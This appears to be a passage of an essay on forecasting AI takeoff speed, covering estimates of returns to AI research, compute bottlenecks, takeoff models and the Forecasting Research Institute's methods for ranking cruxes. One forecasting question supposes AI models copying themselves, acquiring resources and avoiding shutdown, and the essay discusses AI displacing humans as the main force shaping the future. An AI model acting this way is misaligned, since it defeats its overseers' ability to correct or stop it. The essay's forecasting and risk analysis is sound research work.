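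Early data would therefore separate them poorly unless someone measured progress very precisely. If measurements of a doubling time had a standard error of two months, the second doubling would provide only about half a bit of evidence on average, while the sixth would provide nearly 15 bits. With a standard error of one month, the second doubling would provide two bits. Existing measurements are far less precise. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure Forethought cites, that the training efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months that includes both 5.2 and 6.9 months.

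The example also makes the two values of r easier to tell apart than they would be under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions. Those put λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, which makes the feedback loop weaker. β must then be 0.25 if r is 1.2, and 0.375 if r is 0.8. The second doubling would take 5.8 months with the higher r and 6.3 months with the lower, and even the sixth would take 5.0 and 7.8 months.

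A burst of progress would not be good evidence that r is above 1 either. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7, but the first doubling after automation takes one month because so many AI researchers have just started work. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year, although each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. A milestone such as "software improves tenfold in the year after automation" would mostly test the size of the initial speed-up, so a test of r should compare the lengths of successive doublings instead.

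### Estimates of r

Several groups have estimated r from the history of particular fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, measured research effort by counting published papers or their authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents their results alongside other estimates.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
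| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below it.

Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much judgement goes into these numbers. They start from 1.4, an earlier Epoch AI estimate for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, then raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 on the assumption that returns will have worsened by 2030, which gives 1.2. Several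 of these adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1.

Chan and colleagues list biases in both directions. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, and some inventions are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on more hardware, which would make r too high. But most of the estimates exclude improvements made after the main training, which would make r too low. Counting papers could distort the estimate either way. For example, important techniques in language models came from image recognition, so a count of papers on language leaves out some relevant research.

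Chan and colleagues take Ho and Whitfill's figures at face value and calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast. The averages across three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

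Two people could agree on r and still expect very different takeoffs. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the outcome also depends on how much faster software progress becomes at full automation, and on how far software can improve before reaching fundamental limits. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, and that r falls to zero as software reaches those limits.

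They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI progressed more within one year than it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20%, it progressed more than it would in ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

### Compute as a bottleneck

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Beyond some point, more AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for experiments.

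Economists would express this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per worker by σ percent. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and research output hits a ceiling if compute stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion would require in each case. In the notation used above, their conditions are:

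| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β, so r above 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | λ multiplied by labour's share greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their basic specification measures how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. A second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible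 in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The answers conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. By this measure, companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't replace them with labour.

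The data can't settle which specification is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a bigger problem for the second specification, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The basic specification has better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the basic specification were correct.

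Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to a version of the objection that borrows σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which in Forethought's formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, would cap software progress at about six times today's pace however many superhuman researchers were added. Forethought finds a cap below ten implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and make all the code more efficient. It adds that economists have usually studied roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their studies also look at adding workers, not at making them smarter or faster.

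Forethought also argues that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so more experiments can be run on the same hardware. Whitfill and Wu's second specification is designed for the objection that better algorithms also lead companies to train more capable models, so the number of experiments near the frontier doesn't increase. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck. It is weaker if a few leading companies made most of the progress, because a company that kept the same ratio of research to training compute could run as many frontier experiments as before.

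Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. It expects differences within this range of σ to matter little in the early stages, but its formula suggests that they could matter fairly soon. If AI multiplied research labour by a thousand, progress would be about 32 times as fast with a σ of 1, but only 10 times with a σ of 0.83.

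Even if σ is exactly 1, a shortage of compute could keep r below 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. On that assumption, holding compute fixed divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for the same problem only lowered r from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead, their remaining steps would have brought r down to about 0.5. The share of research progress that depends on compute is therefore about as good a crux between these positions as researchers could find.

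### The AI Futures Model

Forethought's models mostly start at the point where AI can do all AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, also covers the approach to that point. It divides progress into three stages:

- AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. The model dates this by extrapolating a benchmark trend and adjusting it for changes in investment and for AI's own help.
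- AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's and which makes all human AI researchers unnecessary.
- AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The last stage has three further milestones. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional. The AI Futures Project warns that its translation from research skill to general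 ability is very rough.

The time from the Automated Coder to the SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly its taste improves. Automated coding helps less if the project is short of compute for experiments. After the SAR, the simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that fizzles out until the project gets more compute. The fastest runs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, a condition similar to r being above 1. At this stage, better coding matters less and less because compute limits how many experiments the project can run.

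Forethought's Davidson and Houlden would therefore watch mainly trends in efficiency to infer the strength of the feedback loop, while the AI Futures Project would watch the quality of AI's research decisions. If AI wrote all of a laboratory's code but research sped up only modestly, that would still fit the AI Futures Model if AI's research decisions were still poor. A better test of that model would be to give AI systems and human researchers the same compute budgets, let each choose their own experiments, and repeat the comparison with every new generation of AI.

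More detail doesn't always produce more distinctive predictions. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. The model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has eight, and METR found that the simplification didn't change the broad conclusions about timing. The simpler model doesn't treat research taste separately and never reaches full automation. In this model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1−*f*). Automating 99% of tasks therefore multiplies effective labour by 100. Research speeds up much less, because it also depends on compute. Even at the top of METR's range for the weight of labour, 100 times as much labour would raise research output only about fivefold if compute stayed fixed.

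METR chose the simpler version partly because one uncertain parameter in the larger model, which governs how the benchmark trend bends, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The two parameters that matter most in the simpler version are β, the difficulty of finding improvements, and *automation velocity*, which measures how much more of the research AI can do for a given gain in effective compute. METR's range for automation velocity implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

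Once AI can do half of a laboratory's research tasks, a tenfold increase in effective compute would raise that share to 82% at the fast end of METR's range and 63% at the slow end. At the fast end, effective labour would then be 5.6 times what the staff could supply without AI, compared with 2.7 times at the slow end. To check such predictions, automation could be measured in the ways METR suggests, by repeatedly testing how much AI speeds up real work or by giving older models the tasks that people now hand to newer ones. "Task" would need a careful definition. METR assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, but Anthropic reported, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, that AI completed only 1% of the company's research work with just high-level supervision that March, and 26% in August.

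### Efficiency, capability and generation time

Two papers from 2026 change what a test of these models should measure. Tadepalli objects that the research equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into efficiency returns, which measure how quickly AI gets cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, and capability returns, which measure how quickly it learns to do the rest.

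An explosion requires both to be above 1. If AI becomes cheaper but doesn't learn new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit the overall pace, and if it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold. The central estimate for capability returns is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which is one reason this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

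Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning how fast AI is becoming able to do longer tasks would remove almost none, although that trend attracts much more public attention. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Finding out that the world was in the fastest fifth would provide about 2.6 bits of evidence for an explosion. A milestone about reducing the compute needed for a fixed task would therefore test the model better than one about doing harder tasks.

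Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the form of the equation. In the standard version, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at a definite date, which in the worked example with an r of 1.2 is after about 46 months. Ord points out that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, one AI system has to help build the next, and each round of this takes time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

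A minimum generation time could matter quite early. In the worked example, the sixth doubling takes three months when r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can already take three months or more. If laboratories can't shorten these runs or find ways around them, each new generation would have to be more than twice as good as the last to keep up with the standard equation. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will accelerate as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and then level off. Someone who saw the acceleration stop might conclude that r had dropped to 1, when laboratories had only reached the shortest possible generation time.

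Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. Growth can be weak at first and much stronger later, or the reverse. An r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but the form of the equation is an auxiliary assumption that either side could blame if its prediction failed. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting the generation time as well as r. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report the generation time.

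A takeoff without infinite growth could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

### Experiments on AI research

These parameters can't be estimated precisely from historical data, which mix too many causes. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, three of which bear on different parts of the models.

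One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. This would measure how far research depends on compute and, if the budgets varied widely enough, how easily labour can replace it (σ). Forethought's formula implies that a team with a tenth of its usual compute would work at 32% of its normal pace if σ is 1, 28% if it is 0.83, and 24% if it is 0.71, so the experiment would need to be very precise to tell these values apart. With a hundredth of the compute, the figures would be 10%, 6% and 4%.

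Even the smaller cut, however, would help show how much research depends on compute. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would still work at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of the compute. If they are right, compute matters much less than the equal weighting in Forethought's formula implies, and the bottleneck is weaker than in most of these calculations.

To isolate the role of data, researchers could also train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, and see how much of the improvement came from each. This would refine the estimate of software growth used to calculate r. If better data account for most past progress, estimates of r probably overstate what AI could achieve by improving algorithms on fixed hardware. Much would then depend on whether AI can generate its own data. It already does so in mathematics and coding, where a computer can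 check the answers, but Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to rely more on slow and costly feedback from the physical world.

Scaling studies would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications by testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If small experiments reliably predict large ones, raw compute is the better measure of what research needs, and AI researchers could make progress with many small experiments. If the predictions fail as models grow, the number of frontier experiments is the better measure, and a fixed stock of chips would hold back even a very large AI workforce. Ho and Whitfill concede that a proper test at the frontier would require a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

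## Measuring how much a milestone would tell us

Frontier training runs are expensive and many milestones can't be checked for years, so it helps to know beforehand which ones are worth testing. We can compare milestones by their *value of information*, which is how much learning the outcome is expected to reduce one person's uncertainty, and their *value of discrimination*, which is how much it is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has applied both measures to a long-running dispute about AI risk.

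### Value of information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by its *entropy*. If someone gives the answer "yes" a probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

Someone at 50% has one full bit of uncertainty, someone at 10% or 90% has 0.47 bits, and someone who is certain has none. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

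Value of information = H(p) − [P(C) × H(p if C) + P(not C) × H(p if not C)]

Here *C* is the event that the milestone is reached, and *p* is the person's credence in one of the views.

The gradual camp gives the battery milestone a 60% chance of being reached, and the sudden camp gives it 10%. Someone evenly split between the camps would give it 35%, and starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which camp is right. Success would raise their credence in gradual takeoff to 86%, leaving 0.59 bits of uncertainty. Failure would lower it to 31%, leaving 0.89 bits. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.79 bits, so the milestone is worth about 0.21 bits in expectation.

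That is much less than the same milestone's average strength of evidence, which was 1.7 bits. Strength of evidence measures how far the odds move, which has no limit, whereas the value of information cannot exceed the uncertainty a person starts with, here one bit. By the same calculation, the prediction that benchmarks will keep rising (95% against 90%) is worth 0.007 bits, about a thirtieth as much as the battery milestone.

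The value of a milestone also depends on a person's starting beliefs. The battery milestone is worth only 0.09 bits to someone already 90% confident of a sudden takeoff, but that person had only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to begin with. To compare people with different starting beliefs, FRI divides the milestone's value by the maximum possible, which is what an oracle would provide by revealing the truth. On that scale, the milestone provides 21% of the maximum for the undecided person and 19% for the confident one.

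### Value of discrimination

A milestone can teach two people a great deal and leave them as far apart as before. FRI measures their disagreement by asking how much accuracy each would gain, on a logarithmic score, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. Adding the two gains together gives, for probabilities *a* and *b*:

Disagreement = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after the result:

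Value of discrimination = D now − [w × D if C + (1−w) × D if not C]

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the milestone. FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose Ana is 80% confident that takeoff will be gradual and Ben is 20% confident, and both accept the 60% and 10% for the battery milestone. Ana then gives the milestone a 50% chance and Ben gives it 20%, so *w* is one third. If AI reaches it, Ana rises to 96% and Ben to 60%. If AI misses it, they fall to 64% and 10%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 percentage points to 36 in the first case and 54 in the second. The expected gap is 48 points, a reduction of 20%. On the logarithmic measure, their expected disagreement also falls by 20%, from 2.4 bits to 1.92.

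Most of that narrowing is possible because Ana and Ben disagree about the milestone itself. A coherent forecaster's current credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So if Ana and Ben gave the milestone the same probability, their expected gap in percentage points would equal today's gap, and their expected disagreement on FRI's measure would stay the same or grow.

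Suppose the milestone is a tripling of the pace of research at a leading AI laboratory. Ana gives this a 55% chance if takeoff will be gradual and 25% if it will be sudden, because in a gradual takeoff weaker AI would already have large effects. Ben reverses the figures because he would take a tripling as the start of a runaway process. Both therefore give the tripling a 49% chance overall. If it happens, Ana's probability of gradual takeoff moves to 90% and Ben's to 10%, and if it doesn't, they move to 71% and 29%. The expected gap is still 60 points, and the expected logarithmic measure rises from 2.4 bits to almost 3. FRI calls a question like this a *divergent* crux, and calls a question that is expected to bring people together a *convergent* crux.

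### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that FRI ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

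They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group. On the calls, each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

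All this changed the forecasts very little. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the second change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because in a survey at the end each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

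One sceptic multiplied a forecast by ten after noticing that it was incoherent. The sceptic had told a colleague that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But someone who expects to raise a forecast on average should have raised it already.

The same rule applies to sceptics, whatever the milestone. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%.

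#### The search for cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all to be settled by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

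To illustrate what a good crux was worth, they describe a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The participant's uncertainty about catastrophe starts at 0.81 bits. It falls to 0.34 bits if the event happens and rises to 0.88 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.77. The crux therefore removes 0.04 bits of uncertainty on average, about 5% of what an oracle would remove by revealing whether the catastrophe will happen.

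That was typical of each concerned participant's best question. For sceptics the equivalent figure was 9.5%, but of a much smaller uncertainty, because a sceptic who gives a probability of 1% has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to begin with.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair.

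| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 5.35%, which is correct on the logarithmic measure. They convert this to a fall in the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but the figures in the table give an expected gap of about 21.7, a reduction of 4.6%. Either way, the gap shrinks by about one percentage point.

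A positive finding would drive Blake and Yael further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes entirely from the more likely case, in which nobody finds these abilities and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

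Such a mismatch can be useful, because a question on which one side expects the other to be badly surprised is a good candidate for a bet. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the sceptics would learn if the concerned group were right about the probability of each event. For the METR question, the median value was about 120 times what the sceptics themselves expected to learn.

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this meant whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. That question would also increase disagreement more than any other, by about 10% for the median pair, because the sceptics mostly didn't care what those researchers thought.

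#### What carries over to takeoff

The study was about catastrophe, not takeoff speed. Two people can agree on every detail of takeoff and still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, so the 5% figure is not an estimate of how informative takeoff milestones could be. Takeoff milestones might well be more informative, because a result in 2030 is closer to takeoff than to the end of the century.

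A few of the questions would also serve as takeoff milestones, though, and they performed unevenly. The question of whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value for the median member of either group. Many participants thought such growth was neither very surprising nor clearly related to the risk. The question of whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 was no better as a shared crux, because the groups' median probabilities were already close, at 70% and 65%.

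One milestone that did better was a hundredfold fall, within one month, in the compute needed for leading performance on a major benchmark. Sceptics gave it a 2% chance and concerned participants 15%, and both groups thought it would be a sign that AI was improving itself. It had the second-highest value of discrimination, but would still close only 1.4% of the median pair's gap.

The two measures can give very different results for the same question. Whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in some year before 2070 was by far the most informative question for the concerned group, worth 8.9% of an oracle's answer to its median member, but it would widen the median disagreement by about 5%. Even the concerned participants interpreted it differently. One said that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, very powerful AI must already exist without having killed everyone,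 which would be reassuring.

The finding most relevant to takeoff came from the two groups' long-term forecasts, not from the cruxes. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% to AI surpassing people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics therefore seem to expect centuries between very able AI and AI that runs the world. This is in effect a disagreement about takeoff, and nobody ranked the cruxes by how well they would resolve it.

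People who disagree a lot can still find a single question about the future whose answer would bring them much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggests they probably won't, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less, but that reasoning only holds for questions they could look up today. In FRI's teaching example, Alice puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, and both would say 60% if they knew that AGI was coming. Alice is 99% sure that it is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Finding out would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation. The sceptics and the concerned group evidently didn't have a disagreement of this kind, or didn't find the question that would expose it.

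### Finding better questions

The value of a crux depends on the question, so FRI also tested a way of producing better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of possible events leading to a final outcome, whose probability changes at each branch. Here the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

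Interviewers first asked each interviewee for their current estimate. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. Interviewers then repeated the process for later dates, each step starting from the one before. FRI offered $1,000 for the best questions, which gave interviewees an incentive to be informative.

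A separate team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. FRI used their answers, along with the views of colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

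Interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but with so few forecasters and questions, that difference could easily have been chance. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. The third most informative question was about a possible takeoff milestone, whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. It was 1.7% as informative as an oracle's answer. A popular question about whether humans and machines would reach parity in intelligence before 2040 was 0.14% as informative.

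Interviews alone probably account for less than the full ninefold gain. The same forecasters had helped select the interview questions they later rated, while the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. FRI kept two low-scoring interview questions as a check, and one, about AI systems buying goods on their own, scored just 0.02%, less than most of the popular questions. Some of the gain therefore came from filtering, which anyone could also apply to popular questions.

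With only eight forecasters, one person can also greatly change a ranking. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. On average, its value was 3.6% of that of an oracle's answer, but one forecaster rated it at 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The first forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their total estimated risk came from this scenario. The answer was coherent, and leaving it out would still give a gain of roughly sixfold.

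Experts rated extinction as far more likely if a serious AI warning of this kind occurred than if it didn't. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a warning might reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. Both can be true, because a conditional forecast reflects what the event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. Forecasters who disagree about a milestone should say which of the two they mean.

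### Ranking five takeoff milestones

The same method works for takeoff. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the values are for someone who starts at 50% on each view.

| Milestone | Due by end of | Chance if gradual | Chance if sudden | Credence in gradual if reached / missed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks keep rising | 2027 | 95% | 90% | 51% / 33% | 0.007 bits |
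| AI triples the pace of research at a leading laboratory | 2027 | 55% | 25% | 69% / 38% | 0.07 bits |
| Compute needed for a fixed task falls a hundredfold in one month | 2028 | 1% | 8% | 11% / 52% | 0.02 bits |
| AI doubles the pace of battery research | 2028 | 60% | 10% | 86% / 31% | 0.21 bits |
| World output grows by 10% in one year | 2035 | 70% | 5% | 93% / 24% | 0.37 bits |

The hundredfold fall in compute would favor a sudden takeoff by 8 to 1, which is stronger evidence than success with the battery milestone would be for a gradual one. But it is so improbable on either view that its expected value as evidence is small. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events *red flags*. They are worth watching for if doing so takes little effort, but someone who relied on them to settle the argument would probably learn almost nothing.

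The ranking is sensitive to the inputs, so the two camps should supply their own. If people who expect a sudden takeoff gave the battery milestone 30% instead of 10%, its value would fall from 0.21 bits to 0.07, no higher than that of the laboratory milestone that is due a year earlier.

### Early answers and decisive ones

The most informative milestone in the table is also the last to resolve. This is common because the views differ most about what happens once takeoff is under way. In the extreme case, the best milestone would be Christiano's criterion itself, whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If the two camps define their views by this criterion, its outcome would provide a full bit of information, but too late for anyone to prepare.

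McCaslin and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off. For experts, questions due between 2050 and 2070 were worth on average 5.9% as much as an oracle's answer, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. For superforecasters, the difference was slight, at 1.5% compared with 1.2%. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the size of the experts' difference is uncertain.

A simple correction is to multiply each milestone's value by the chance that the answer will arrive in time to be useful. Suppose takeoff has a 10% chance of beginning before the end of 2028 and a 60% chance of beginning before the end of 2035. The battery milestone is then worth 0.19 bits and the growth milestone 0.15, which reverses their order. The growth milestone is worth nothing to a government that must decide in 2029.

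### Counting the same evidence twice

Several early milestones can make up for the lack of a late one, provided they don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a second milestone concerns research on new materials, and the camps again give it 60% and 10%. If its result is independent of the battery result on each view, the two together provide 0.37 bits, about as much as the growth milestone and seven years sooner. Even with this independence, the total is less than twice the 0.21 bits from one milestone, because the first result leaves less uncertainty for the second to remove.

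But batteries depend on materials, so the results would probably be correlated. Suppose that on the gradual view the materials milestone has a 90% chance if AI reaches the battery milestone and 15% if it doesn't, and that on the sudden view the figures are 55% and 5%. The overall probabilities are still 60% and 10%, so each milestone is as informative as before on its own, but together they provide only 0.25 bits of information.

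| | Independent results | Correlated results |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if AI reaches both | 36 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| Credence in gradual takeoff afterwards | 97% | 91% |
| Value of the pair | 0.37 bits | 0.25 bits |

Multiplying 6 by 6 would count much of the evidence twice, because the materials result should count only for what it adds to the battery result. After a success with batteries, a success with materials favors gradual takeoff by 90 to 55, or about 1.6 to 1.

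Forecasters should therefore choose milestones one at a time. After picking the best, they can estimate how probable each of the others would be on each view given the first result, and rank them again. In this example, the materials milestone adds less than 0.04 bits to the battery milestone. The laboratory milestone is worth only a third as much on its own, but it adds 0.05 bits if its result is independent of the others, so it would be the better second choice.

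The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) adversarial collaboration didn't collect the forecasts needed to estimate the combined effect of several cruxes. Participants considered each crux separately, and FRI lists the correlations between cruxes among its open questions. So nobody knows whether ten cruxes that each close a few percent of the gap would together close a third of it or hardly more than the best one alone.

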